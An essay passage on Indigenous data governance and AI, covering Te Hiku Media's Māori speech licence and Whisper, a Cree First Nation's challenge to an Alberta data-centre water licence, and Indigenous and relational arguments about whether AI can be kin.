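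Te Hiku governs all this with a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Contributors still own what they recorded, and The Spinoff reports that the licence forbids using the tools for discrimination or surveillance. According to ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, outside partners have to accept the licence, and everything Te Hiku makes has to benefit Māori. Under one version, Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* for its transcription service, whoever submits a recording remains its guardian and may let the service learn from it if the *tikanga*, or customary rules, that go with the recording allow this. With many commercial services, the company may train on what people upload unless they turn this off in the settings.

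Companies including Lionbridge, an American firm that supplied speech data to technology companies, offered Te Hiku money for recordings of Māori speech, and Te Hiku refused. New Zealand schools had punished children for speaking Māori well into the twentieth century, and the team didn't want those children's descendants to have to pay for subscriptions to get the language back. Te Hiku also decided against putting the recordings online for anyone to use, because large companies had the computers to profit from them and most Māori communities didn't.

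Openness would have had advantages, especially for researchers working on other small languages. Te Hiku addresses this through Papa Reo, a seven-year, government-funded project that helps other communities build their own speech tools. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, could therefore refuse companies without keeping the methods secret.

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Chandran (2023) reports in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that this included 1,381 hours of Māori, slightly more than Te Hiku's archive and its campaign combined. Some of Whisper's Māori audio may not be Māori, since OpenAI's researchers found that most of their supposed Welsh translation data was English. OpenAI had not asked Māori for any of it. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) objected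 in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* on behalf of the Papa Reo team.

Whisper weakened Te Hiku's control without breaking its licence. The licence binds people who get recordings or tools from Te Hiku, but a developer can now transcribe Māori speech with Whisper without agreeing to Te Hiku's terms. Te Hiku still has better data, because its team knows who is speaking, in which dialect, and what the stories are about. Keegan thinks that building a Māori generative model from scratch would cost too much, and that it makes more sense to adapt general models, giving them controlled access to collections that Māori keep in their own repositories. Māori therefore get most of their bargaining power from material they have not yet published.

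Māori also use general-purpose AI models. At the 2025 national festival of *kapa haka* (Māori performing arts), the group Angitū performed a piece about AI that it had partly composed with ChatGPT and then refined. Its leader, Pere Wihongi, spoke to the audience about the technology's benefits and warned of its dangers.

### Does refusal bind anyone once data are public?

In *Māori language governance & removal*, a post on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, the user mmitchell proposed that OpenAI work with Māori on how their data could be used, and retrain Whisper without the Māori recordings. A refusal would seem to require exactly this. Someone replied that the request was on the page of an English-only version. Even if OpenAI had retrained the multilingual version, it couldn't have recalled the copies that people had already downloaded.

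The law offers limited help. Copyright protects a recording for a time but doesn't protect a language. Countries disagree about whether developers need permission to train on copyrighted work, and a licence binds only those who accept it.

Those who refuse have a stronger moral case. Someone who puts a recording online agrees to let people hear it, but doesn't necessarily agree to let a company build a product from it. Even if she did, her agreement wouldn't settle the matter if the recording held something she had no authority to release. In many legal systems, a person who innocently buys a stolen painting has to give it back. A developer who learns that its training data included restricted material is in a similar position, except that returning the material wouldn't undo the copying.

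OpenAI can still leave Māori audio out of its next model. It would have lost very little by removing this audio from Whisper's training data, since Māori made up only about 0.2 percent of the total. The Declaration also calls for redress when others have taken a people's cultural property without consent, which might mean money or a share in deciding how the next model handles the language. But removal could be the wrong remedy if Māori speakers use the tool and would rather OpenAI improved it.

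Duties to seek consent must weaken as material spreads and ages. In 1820 a missionary and a Cambridge linguist published a Māori grammar with help from the chiefs Hongi Hika and Waikato, and few would say that linguists need permission to use it today. The duties are strongest where a community restricted the material when it was recorded, or where continued use does new harm, as it would with a map of burial places.

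### Water from the Smoky River

The Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation has about 4,000 members and reserve land near the Smoky River in northwestern Alberta, within the Treaty 8 area. Wonder Valley is a $70 billion data centre campus that the investor Kevin O'Leary wants to build south of Grande Prairie. It would need 7.5 gigawatts of power, though *O’Leary Data Centre Megaproject Faces Two New Applications for Judicial Reviews* (MacPherson, 2026) gives the figure as nine. Even 7.5 gigawatts would be 25 times the capacity of the Bell Canada centre near Regina, which *New AI Data Centre sparks concerns* (Raine, 2026) describes as set to be the country's largest purpose-built data centre. The full campus would use 24 million cubic metres of water a year. The dispute so far is about a licence for 6 million, which went to the Municipal District of Greenview, not the company.

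- **March 2020 to August 2021:** Alberta consults the Nation about selling the land to Greenview. By the Nation's account, it raises 57 concerns about water, and officials say they will consider environmental ones when somebody applies for water.
- **February 2024:** Alberta gives Greenview a preliminary certificate for the full 24 million cubic metres. Appel (2026), in *O’Leary data centre faces setback in court*, reports that officials had said this would require consulting the Nation, but nobody notified it.
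- **November 2024:** Greenview asks about a licence for 6 million. Within a week, Alberta's Aboriginal Consultation Office decides that the effect on treaty rights would be negligible and that no consultation is necessary. It doesn't tell the Nation.
- **December 2024:** O'Leary's company, the province and Greenview announce Wonder Valley.
- **February 2025:** Greenview applies for the licence on the 10th. On the 14th the minister for Indigenous relations writes to the Nation that there is no application.
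- **April 2025:** Alberta grants the licence on the 7th, and the Nation receives a copy at a meeting with ministers two days later.
- **October 2025:** The Nation asks a court to review the licence.
- **August 2026:** Justice Parminder Johal refuses to let the company, O'Leary Digital, strike out the Nation's case or join it. The company appeals, as Walker (2026), in *O’Leary Digital appeal adds new front*, reports.
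- **September and October 2026:** The Nation files two more challenges. One is to Alberta's decision to exempt the project from an environmental impact assessment. The other is to its decision to consult at the lowest level, which gave the Nation 15 working days to respond to the plans.

The court was due to hear the water case in December 2026 (Weisberg, 2026, *Kevin O’Leary-backed data centre campus facing 3 judicial reviews by First Nation*). At the start of that month, no court had yet decided whether Alberta should have consulted the Nation about the licence.

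The best argument for Alberta is that the licence takes very little water. The Nation had also appealed to the Alberta Environmental Appeals Board, which dismissed the appeal in April 2026. In *Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation v Designated Director under the Water Act* (2026), the chair, Barbara Johnston, accepted that members drink from the river and fish, hunt and trap near the point where Greenview would take the water, but she found no evidence that this licence would directly harm them. The licence covers about 0.0556 percent of the river's yearly flow, and less than 1 percent on any day. On the same figures, the full 24 million cubic metres would be about 0.22 percent of the yearly flow.

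The Nation replied that it would have gathered the evidence through consultation, by visiting the site, interviewing elders and trapline holders, and hiring experts on fish and climate. This is only partly convincing, since the Nation could have asked the holder of a trapline a few kilometres away to testify without any consultation. But nobody outside the company could study the project's effects without knowing what the project was. In January 2025 Paul Palandjian, a company executive, told Chief Sheldon Sunshine that there was "no project". When the company later argued that the water was meant for it, it showed the court five readable pages of a 59-page agreement. Palandjian says that the company has worked in good faith to consult the Nation from the beginning.

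Consent has to be sought in advance, but in this case there was no obvious time to seek it. The land sale came too early to discuss water, the licence was supposedly too small to matter, and the developer had not applied for anything in its own name. Dividing a project into stages can make each stage seem too small to require anyone's consent. To prevent this, a government would have to describe the whole project and ask for consent before approving any part. Fasken's *Dispute Over AI Data Centre Water Rights Continues* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, warns developers that relying on a third party to obtain approvals is a risk for them too.

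In court, the Nation relies on its treaty and on Canada's constitution, so the judge doesn't have to decide whether anyone owes duties to a river. Sunshine says he isn't against development. He wants the information in advance so that the Nation can "use our own judgment to agree with them or not". He is asking for the Nation to have the power to consent, but Canadian law may give it only the right to a better consultation.

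### When people ask whether to adopt AI at all

The Relational Futures project in Australia left room for people to say that they didn't want AI, whereas consultations about technology usually begin with how to introduce it. Bronwyn Carlson and Tamika Worrell, Indigenous scholars at Macquarie University, asked Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people how they encounter AI in everyday life. *Relational Futures* reports that 36 people answered an online survey and 22 took part in yarning circles, which are group conversations in an Aboriginal style.

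*No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility* (Carlson and Worrell, 2026) reports that participants had limited trust in AI and that many were clearly willing to refuse it. They distrusted the institutions that would use AI rather than technology in general, and their views came after the Australian government's Robodebt scheme had wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients on the basis of automated calculations. They also raised environmental harm and the oversimplification of Indigenous knowledge, which a check for privacy breaches alone would miss.

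Some worried that governments would use AI to fill gaps in underfunded services. This affects whether consent is free, because if a chatbot is the only counsellor within 200 kilometres, a person who agrees to use it had no other counsellor to choose.

Other participants saw benefits, and one was most afraid that Indigenous people would be left behind if they had no part in designing these systems. Because the project had at most 58 participants, out of nearly a million Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, it can't show how common either view is. Carlson and Worrell offer it as a first qualitative baseline, but its initial findings are enough to show that a government can't assume consent. Macquarie University's *Relational Futures* (2026) recommends formal decision-making roles for Indigenous people in governing AI, and community control over data in every AI system.

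The researchers also showed participants a picture of an imaginary "AI Elder" that might give cultural advice. Participants asked whom it would speak for and whom it would answer to.

### Who speaks for a people

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples requires states to deal with a people's own representative institutions, but some peoples have more than one. The company building the Coastal GasLink pipeline in British Columbia signed agreements with all 20 elected First Nations councils along the route. Most hereditary chiefs of the Wet'suwet'en opposed the pipeline, and in early 2020 their supporters blocked railways across Canada. The councils exist under Canada's Indian Act, mainly to run reserves. The hereditary chiefs of the Wet'suwet'en and Gitxsan had brought the case in which the Supreme Court, in 1997, set out the meaning of Aboriginal title to land. It is doubtful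 that the company's agreements with the councils gave it the consent of the people whose title was at stake.

An outsider seeking consent should at least not choose an institution because it is more likely to agree. The outsider can ask which body has authority over the land or knowledge under the people's own law, and wait if members still disagree about that. Waiting favours those who want nothing built, but it is usually the smaller mistake, because the people can still consent later, whereas a pipeline or a published dataset is hard to undo.

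Consent is harder to settle for languages, because no single body governs them. Te Hiku, a broadcaster, answers for the recordings people entrusted to it, but dozens of iwi speak Māori and nobody elected it to represent them. If any one iwi could release the whole language or forbid its use, the most willing or the most reluctant would decide for everyone. Each can reasonably decide about its own recordings, stories and speakers, as the three iwi may do for Katipa's voice. That leaves the ordinary vocabulary, which no iwi can withhold from the others. Delay can also do permanent harm, because a language with few fluent speakers loses something each time one of them dies.

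Sometimes the proposal comes from inside the community. In Waswanipi, a Cree community in northern Quebec, E-New Data Corp has proposed a "green edge data centre". Quinn (2026), in *Digital Sovereignty*, reports passionate opposition from community members on social media, while supporters say the critics have misunderstood the project's purpose and scale. According to the opponents' website, the project received money from a body of the Cree Nation Government in 2024, and the company is also seeking contracts with NORAD, the North American air defence command. Opponents who want data kept under Cree control might object to military customers, and supporters could say that a data centre in the community would give the Cree that control.

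Free, prior and informed consent is a rule for how outsiders should treat a people, so it doesn't cover how the Cree of Waswanipi should reach their own decisions. They could vote, or keep talking until nobody objects strongly enough to block a proposal. A vote can override a family whose trapline lies beside the site, while a search for consensus can let one determined person stop everyone else. O'Loughlin's advice to attend to one's relations together with others suits a community of this size, where people must go on living together afterwards. Whichever method they choose, a member who opposes a Cree-run archive and loses should still be able to keep her own voice out of it.

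## Can a machine be a relative?

A community that builds its own AI system still has to decide how its members should relate to it. In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Lewis and colleagues propose that people count AI among their relatives. They were responding to Joi Ito, who wanted AI to serve human flourishing, and objected that this still put human beings at the centre. Their proposal covers robot dogs and the background programs that run networks, as well as any future conscious machines.

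Three of the authors argue separately that a machine can be a relative, each drawing on their own people's ideas without claiming to speak for that people. Their arguments support rather different conclusions.

### Arista: AI as land that feeds

Noelani Arista suggests writing AI as *ʻĀIna*, a pun on *ʻāina*, the Hawaiian word for land, and treating it as people should treat whatever nourishes them. She draws on the story of Hāloa, the stillborn son of the sky father Wākea and his daughter Hoʻohōkūikalani. The kalo (taro) plant grew from his buried body, and in the usual telling Hawaiians descend from a second son, also named Hāloa. Kalo is therefore an elder brother who feeds people, and they tend him in return. Hawaiians still avoid arguing when poi, which is made from kalo, is on the table.

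Arista judges AI by *pono*, meaning balance or rightness, which people assess by the health of the land and its people together. She thinks AI currently fails this standard because its developers imagine a tool or slave that increases their own *mana* (power and prestige), and because it strains the earth.

This argument is about how to make and treat AI, and it doesn't show that AI is a relative. Kalo is kin by descent and has long fed people. A company's language model has no place in that genealogy, and its data centres take water and power from the land. Arista's pun works better as a demand on developers, who would have to build AI that feeds the people and places it depends on for it to deserve the name.

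### Pechawis: everything has a place

Archer Pechawis bases his argument on wahkohtowin, the Cree concept of kinship, and assumes conscious machines like those in science fiction. As he understands Cree thought, everything, animate or not, has a place in the circle of kinship, so AI does too.

At a dinner in early 2018, he put the idea to friends, who were mostly Native and came from several nations. Most of them opposed it, and their vehemence surprised him. One guest later wrote to him that there was reason to be cautious about making AI kin because people had already advanced it as "exploitative, capitalist technology".

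Keith Goulet, a keeper of Cree language and knowledge, also told Pechawis that he would call an AI *nisîmis* if it were a younger sibling and *nimis* if it were an older sister. When Pechawis asked whether he would accept one into his own circle, Goulet said "yes, but with a proviso", and added that he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild. He also thought that many Cree people would flatly refuse.

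Goulet and the dinner guests may disagree less than they seem to. If the circle includes everything, it includes radios too, so adding AI commits nobody to much. The guests were probably resisting something closer, such as welcoming an AI as they would a person. Goulet's proviso lets someone accept the kinship and still ask how close it is. His kinship terms make that question harder to avoid, because Cree people owe different things to a younger brother and an older sister. An AI model might count as younger because a company released it last year, or as older because it has processed more text than any elder could read.

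Pechawis has a political reason for wanting the relationship. He fears powerful AI systems that work for governments and corporations and act on the values that led to genocide against Indigenous peoples. Indigenous programmers could build better ones, using programming languages grounded in Cree understanding. But by his estimate, Indigenous people make up only about 5 percent of the population in Canada and 2 percent in the United States, so they would build only a tiny share of the world's AI. He therefore suggests befriending other people's machines as well. A curious AI could learn Cree, and its hosts might invite it to ceremonies.

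This plan works only if the machine can change how it behaves because of what its hosts teach it. Today, the company that runs a model decides what the model learns from. A family that shared its ceremonies with such a model might give the company material that their nation had restricted, without changing the model at all.

### Kite: nobody can make a spirit

Suzanne Kite starts from a Lakota account in which a powerful being, Tákuškaŋškaŋ, gives breath and spirit to everything that has them. Spirits come from the stars. Human beings can see them, draw them out and even bribe them, but cannot create them. On this account, a machine could not wake up by itself or be given life by an inventor, as happens in science fiction. If a computer has a spirit, it came from elsewhere and may have been there before anyone installed the software.

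Kite adds that she isn't arguing about which things are intelligent enough to deserve a relationship. Her grandfather, Standing Cloud (Bill Stover), regards stones as ancestors who speak and want to help. Computers are made of minerals, so for Kite, a relationship with AI is also one with the stones and the mines. "Relations with AI are therefore relations with exploited resources," she writes.

Kite's argument is the hardest of the three to dismiss because it assumes nothing about software. Someone who thinks a chatbot is only an elaborate calculator can still owe something to the place its metal came from. For the same reason, the argument doesn't show that the program is a relative. A company can copy a model to new processors and scrap the old ones, so the same model then depends on different stones. Kite would probably answer that no program runs without materials, and that separating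 the two is the habit she is criticising. But she derives duties to particular stones and places, and a model isn't tied to any particular stones.

Kite also quotes Vine Deloria Jr.'s remark that any damn fool can treat a living thing as if it were a machine. Deloria assumes that machines and living things differ, whereas Kite holds that nothing is safe from a way of thinking that lets people enslave a single object. Her claim is doubtful as a prediction about people, since many who think of a hammer as a mere tool have opposed slavery.

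The Lakota also have a ceremony, the *huŋká*, for making relatives of people who were not born relatives. It might suit machines, since they are not born into families, but it requires much more of a person than signing up for a companion app. According to the account Kite quotes, someone who wants the relationship should first consider whether he can provide the feasts, and should then give away all his possessions.

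### Two tests and a measure, applied to a language model

John Miller and Áila Kel Katajamäki O'Loughlin set out their kinship theories in the 2024 American Philosophical Association issue. Anyone can apply those theories to a present-day language model, though the two were not writing about machines.

On Miller's first test, something is my kin if I depend on it for my existence. A language model fails this test for almost everyone, because its users could live without it. There may be exceptions. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) cites a survey of 1,006 student users of Replika, a companion chatbot, in which 3 percent reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Like people saved by a seat belt, some of those roughly thirty students might say they owe it their lives.

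On his other test, something is my kin if nobody can fully understand me without reference to it. A lonely man's biographer could leave out the program that tidied his emails, but not the AI companion he had talked to every night for three years. In 2023 Replika's maker changed its companions' personalities, and Pasandi and Pasandi report a Harvard Business School finding that this worsened users' mental health. A model could therefore be kin to some users and not to others, as a relational view should lead us to expect. But nobody could fully understand an alcoholic without reference to alcohol either, and few people would call alcohol kin.

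The tests give a clearer result on whether people can be a machine's relatives. A language model would not exist without the millions of people who wrote its training text, and nobody could fully explain it without mentioning them. If a model can have kin, these people are its kin, including the Māori speakers whose recordings OpenAI used for Whisper. A model can't give anything back to them, so any obligation to do so would fall on the company that owns it.

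Miller also says that kinship is always with someone in particular, and with an AI companion it is hard to say who that would be. The model is a file of numbers, and the company runs many copies of it at once. A companion is a name, a manner and a store of memories added to the file, and the company can replace the file while keeping the rest. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity*, treat the continuity of a relationship as a basis for a robot's standing. That would make the companion a better candidate for kinship than the file, but Replika's maker has changed the companion too.

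Under O'Loughlin's relation-measure, a machine can be a relative, since anything related to anything else has moral standing, and a model is related to its users and to the river that cools its servers. This holds whether or not the model is conscious. However, a spam filter and a landmine have standing for the same reason. Her theory forbids violating a model's dignity, but it leaves open whether deleting an old version would do so. She argues that rocks have already done their duty to us because the land has sustained everyone alive, but that reason doesn't extend to a product that most living people grew up without. If a model's interests conflicted with the river's, both would count, as they do with the trout and the native fish.

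Kinship with a machine would not necessarily stop people from using it. Miller (2025), in *Wahkootowin Vegetarianism*, asks when it is okay to eat one's kin, a question that is open only if kinship permits some uses of a relative.

### The relational turn in robot ethics

Two philosophers had been arguing since about 2010 that relationships settle the moral standing of robots, and they had not started from Indigenous thought. They are Mark Coeckelbergh, at the University of Vienna, and David Gunkel, at Northern Illinois University. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, criticise what they call the properties approach, which has three steps:

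1. Some property, such as sentience, is sufficient for moral standing.
2. This entity has that property.
3. So this entity has moral standing.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh object to basing moral status on an entity's properties, because nobody can be sure which property matters or whether another being has it. They also think that in practice people first treat something as a *who* or a *what*, then find properties to justify this. They conclude that we should ask how an entity stands in relation to us. Gunkel draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who argued that another has a claim on me before I know what that other is. Coeckelbergh emphasises language, since calling something "just a machine" helps to determine how people treat it.

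Like the kinship theories, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's relational approach rejects the Cartesian individual and allows a river to have standing without a mind. Both philosophers cite *Making Kin with the Machines* in support, and Coeckelbergh has also considered what a robot in an ubuntu culture would be like.

Henrik Skaug Sætra, one of their critics, objects that how we relate to things depends on their properties, so a relational account of moral standing still rests on properties. They reply that properties do matter, but as they appear to us within a relationship. This answers Sætra but creates a serious problem in the case of AI, because companies design how their products appear. If apparent feelings help give a chatbot moral standing, a company can increase that standing by making the feelings more convincing.

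Other critics say that the approach leads to relativism. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that standing, once a society has established it, is a social fact that no individual can change at will. But slavery was also an established social fact, and they want to criticise such exclusions. To do so, they, like Menkiti, need a standard from outside the society doing the excluding.

In *Thinking unwise*, Barrow argues that Gunkel's view is human-centred, because a human being has to assess each case, and that it offers too little guidance about what to do. The first objection points to a difference between Gunkel and O'Loughlin, for whom a pebble on a beach that nobody has visited already has standing. If standing depended on a thing's relation to us, the pebble would have none until someone visited.

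*Dangerous liaisons*, an article on social AI, raises the question of how such machines affect the moral standing of human beings, which philosophers have discussed much less. Some who do discuss it say that human standing also comes from the practices through which people learn to respect one another. If they are right, the time people spend in those practices matters. Someone who spends every evening with an AI companion, which they can interrupt without causing offence, gets little practice with people who mind being interrupted.

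### Tiers and bundles

Pasandi and Pasandi turn the relational approach into a framework called RELATE, which sorts AI systems by the relationship they create with their users. Tier 0 covers tools such as search engines, which create no special obligations. Tier 1 systems, such as film recommenders, adapt to the user and should be open about doing so. Tier 2 systems have memory and adjust to the user's emotions, and their designers are accountable for the attachment that results. For companion apps, at tier 3, Pasandi and Pasandi call for "graduated moral consideration".

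Pasandi and Pasandi place LaMDA, a Google chatbot, at tier 2. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient. Google denied this and later fired him. Pasandi and Pasandi point out that both sides argued about whether LaMDA was conscious, but neither asked which design choices had led a trained engineer to believe it was.

RELATE is more convincing as a way of protecting users than as an account of what people owe to machines. It justifies the duties at tier 3 by the imbalance of power between a product designed to produce attachment and a user who really feels it, which is a reason to look after the user. If a higher tier also gave the product a claim of its own, a company could strengthen that claim by making the product more addictive.

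In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers because doing so is useful. They set aside the question of what a person really is. Societies can divide the bundle, so an AI agent might have "sanctionability without suffrage", meaning that a court could penalise it but it could not vote.

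Leibo and colleagues take their model from maritime law. Because a ship's owner may be far away or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay for the harm it caused. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and goes on running after its owner dies. If it then does damage, a court could seize its funds. A ship is itself worth something, but seizing an agent's funds would work only if it had some, and a cautious owner could make sure that it had very little.

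Leibo and colleagues also discuss the Whanganui River, which the Whanganui people regard as an ancestor. They imagine a family that for decades consults a chatbot trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages, and a small community whose "digital elder" has taught its children for generations. They ask whether the descendants might come to see such a machine as an ancestor they have a duty to care for.

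This example fits their theory badly. They say personhood is about how strangers should treat one another, and they treat the norms among friends and family, which grow out of a particular shared history, as separate. The river's legal status falls under the norms for strangers, but an ancestor is family. They also call the river's legal personhood a pragmatic choice, which fairly describes what Parliament did. But the Whanganui people called the river their ancestor long before it helped them in court, presumably because they thought it was true.

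### Ancestry, land and reciprocity

These accounts resemble the Indigenous ones in what they reject, but they leave out much of what makes someone a relative.

Ancestry is almost entirely absent from these accounts. For Gunkel, a claim can arise at a first meeting, and under RELATE, six months of daily conversation counts as a long relationship. Hāloa's story, by contrast, places people in a line of descent in which the plant came first. The digital elder comes closest to this kind of kinship, because it would have interacted with people's great-grandparents.

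The AI proposals treat land mainly as something that systems can damage. RELATE's principle of ecological accountability counts a system's mines, water and energy as part of its body, so it would be incoherent to care for the system while ruining the places that supply it. Kite would agree, but she would also want to know who belongs to those places and what their protocols are. Leibo and colleagues hold that an AI agent needs an "address" so that others can find it and hold it responsible, and they suggest that a cryptographic key could serve as one. For Burkhart, a key could not replace a place, because people have lived in places and been fed by them.

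Reciprocity fares a little better, because a bundle of rights and responsibilities runs in both directions and a court can enforce both. RELATE places duties mostly on designers. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh write more about how we respond to the machine than about what it gives back.

*An Afro-Communitarian Relational Theory of AI's Moral Status* (2025) keeps the two-way requirement, granting an AI moral standing only to the extent that it can relate to others in communion and they can relate to it. It holds that some AI qualifies to a degree because it can behave morally. As in Metz's theory, standing depends on what the machine can do, so a user's affection isn't enough. But for others to relate to a being in Metz's sense of communion, that being must have a life that can go well or badly, and good behaviour towards others does not show that a machine has one.

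### The case against

Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk, the best-known opponents of robot rights, are also critics of Descartes. They argue in *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020) that robots are artefacts that come out of human life and shape it, and so are not the kind of thing that could have rights. They also reject the opposing slogan that robots should be our slaves. In their view, the debate draws attention away from biased systems, lost privacy and exploited workers, which mostly harm people with the least power. Someone can therefore hold that relationships make persons and still deny that any machine is one.

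Giving machines standing can also hide the people responsible for them. A chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip. When he went to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* reports that in October 2026 Pope Leo XIV similarly warned that granting rights or legal personhood to AI systems could obscure human responsibility.

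Workers can be overlooked in the same way. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that Kenyan workers earning less than two dollars an hour had read and labelled descriptions of abuse so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT less toxic. A user who thanks the chatbot for its tact gives it credit that these workers deserve. Kite's list of everyone a computer affects would include them, but thinking of the chatbot as a relative would not, by itself, bring them to mind.

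The objection from reciprocity is about products that companies build to please their users. Pasandi and Pasandi cite the theorists Muldoon and Parke, who use "cruel companionship" for products that promise intimacy while ruling out real reciprocity. A companion that is available at any hour and seldom disagrees gives up nothing by being there. If its maker measures success by how long people keep using it, its warmth also serves the maker's interests.

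Miller's requirement that kinship be direct helps explain why it is hard to count the companion as kin. Nobody stands between the daughter and her father, but a company stands between the user and the companion, charging for it and deciding what it will say. The user may believe he is in a relationship with the companion when his actual relationship is with the company. That the companion gives nothing up is a weaker objection, because the father with dementia gives nothing material and a river doesn't decide to feed anyone, yet both can still be kin.

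### Replies

Lewis and colleagues can say that most of this is irrelevant, because they never asked for robot rights. Kinship and legal personhood are different things, as the arguments about rivers showed, and a machine could be a relative while its owner paid for all the damage it did. Kinship might even increase the owner's responsibility. In its position paper, the working group tells developers to attend to the relationship they are building, and the fact that a four-year-old is a person in his own right does not excuse his parents. This is a good answer to Air Canada if the maker counts as the parent. But a company could also use the comparison with a child to ask the public to be patient with its machine.

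Another reply is that treating machines as slaves harms human beings. Lewis and colleagues, whose own peoples were declared less than human by scientists and preachers, say that the mindset of slavery debases every human relationship it touches, including the master's. This may be true, but it is a claim about habits, and they support it with history rather than studies of people who use machines. It also resembles Kant's view of animals, because people would owe the duty to treat machines well to human beings, not to the machines.

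The objection from reciprocity applies to companies' products, not to every possible machine. Pechawis concedes that his guests' fears are well founded, and one of them put the worry conditionally, saying that things don't bode well for AI if exploitation is the route. A community could run a small model on its own computers, with no company in between, and its members could inspect and change the model. Someone would still have to decide what it says, but that could be one of the user's relatives.

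Being man-made does not rule something out as a relative. A Māori meeting house usually bears the name of an ancestor and represents the ancestor's body, and speakers greet it directly. The people who gather there descend from that ancestor, the house stands on their land, and they look after it and it shelters them. A general-purpose chatbot has none of these ties, but a community's own archive of recorded voices could have all of them.

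Birhane and van Dijk's argument is also weaker against machines that might one day feel something. Pasandi and Pasandi cite a 2023 review by neuroscientists and philosophers, which found that no AI system at the time met the criteria for consciousness in the main scientific theories, but that future systems plausibly could. If a machine could suffer, people would have a reason not to hurt it, even if it was made in a factory and was no one's relative. Kinship would then matter for further duties, such as whether anyone had to keep it running.

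Even the most promising case, the archive that becomes a digital elder, has a difficulty that the meeting house doesn't. The meeting house's carvings stay as the carvers left them, but a language model trained on an ancestor's recordings produces sentences she never spoke. The Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people who saw a picture of an imaginary "AI Elder" asked whom it would answer to. A human elder who gives bad advice has to face the family afterwards. If the machine advised a grandson to sell the family's land, his relatives would have to decide whether the ancestor would have said so, and they would be arguing with the people who trained the machine.

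## Objections to borrowing the frameworks

Critics object to outsiders borrowing these frameworks, and several of the critics are Indigenous scholars who hold relational views themselves. The outsider may be an engineer who takes wahkohtowin as a design principle, a philosopher who cites the Whanganui River to make a point about robots, or someone who trained the ancestor's machine but was not part of her family. The critics mostly object to what outsiders do with the ideas, so they could be right even if relationships do make persons.

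### Taking the ideas and leaving the people

Zoe Todd, the Métis scholar who counts oil as kin, directed the best-known complaint at anthropology. Many anthropologists have taken what they call the "ontological turn". When a hunter tells them that jaguars are people, they now treat this as an account of what exists and ask what follows from it, instead of recording it as a mistaken belief about a world that science describes correctly.

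Todd (2016), in *An Indigenous Feminist's Take On The Ontological Turn*, found little respect for Indigenous thinkers in such borrowing, though it sounds respectful. She had heard the French theorist Bruno Latour lecture in Edinburgh on the climate as a matter of common concern. His account reminded her of Sila, an Inuit concept that includes weather, air and breath. She waited for him to credit Inuit or other Indigenous thinkers, but he never mentioned them.

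Todd objects to more than missing citations. She says that the "work and labour" of Indigenous thinkers informs many current trends in European and American scholarship, while universities remain colonial in their structure. If students learn relational thinking from Latour, departments will look for people who can teach Latour. The borrowed ideas also lose their politics. Uneven Earth's *Decolonizing nature, the academy, and Europe* describes Todd's research on people's relationships with fish and the legal orders that Indigenous people set up to maintain those relationships. Someone who borrows only the idea that fish are relatives leaves out the laws about who may catch them.

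The editors of the American Philosophical Association's journal on Native American and Indigenous philosophy refuse extractive work that uses such philosophy "merely to solve the philosophical or practical problems generated by Western thinking". This rule was not in the association's 2020 submission guidelines but was in the 2023 version.

Much of AI ethics would seem to fall under this rule, because Western companies created most of the machines and the problems that come with them. But the word "merely" limits the rule, much as it limits Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. The same journal published a paper in which John Miller used wahkohtowin to criticise Darwall. He was working out a Métis ethics, which would be worth having even if nobody had read Darwall. A paper that used wahkohtowin only to make a chatbot more polite would have no purpose apart from the chatbot.

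The best reply to the charge of extraction is that taking someone's idea, unlike taking their land, does not deprive them of it. Indigenous philosophers also publish in order to be read. Kat Wehrheim points out in a 2024 issue of an American Philosophical Association journal that contributors to its first issue, in 2001, wanted debate between traditions, provided it was genuine debate. She also argues from the climate emergency, which she compares to the West having pushed everyone off a cliff. She thinks it is unfair to ask people who did none of the pushing how to open a parachute, but even more unfair not to ask, because the impact will destroy everyone's home.

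Wehrheim's argument justifies asking to use these ideas, but not taking them without consent, which people tend to skip in emergencies, as Whyte warned. The comparison with land is also only partly right. An idea isn't used up, but jobs, money and the authority to say what an idea means are all limited. In 2019 South Africa's rooibos industry agreed to pay Khoi and San groups 1.5 percent of the farm-gate price of the tea, because it had built a business on their ancestors' knowledge of the plant. The Khoi and San can still drink the tea themselves, and the payment was for a share in what others had earned from it.

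In *Recentering the Turn*, Lawres and Sanger (2022), two Euro-American archaeologists who accept Todd's criticism, offer anthropologists an easier remedy. They ask colleagues to draw directly on Native philosophers such as Cordova and Burkhart instead of fitting Indigenous ideas into Heidegger's or Latour's theories, and they supply a reading list. Anyone who writes about relational AI could easily do the same, so there is little excuse not to. However, a paper can cite twenty Native philosophers and still bring their peoples nothing. The objection that borrowing is extractive is therefore sound for much actual borrowing. Honest citation meets the part of the objection that concerns credit, but a borrower who makes money or a career from the ideas owes something more.

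### When ethics takes the place of land

Eve Tuck, who is Unangax̂, and K. Wayne Yang worry about well-meaning people who do cite their sources. In *Decolonization is not a metaphor* (2012), they say that decolonisation "brings about the repatriation of Indigenous land and life". They object when teachers speak of "decolonizing our schools", because the teachers usually mean improving the syllabus.

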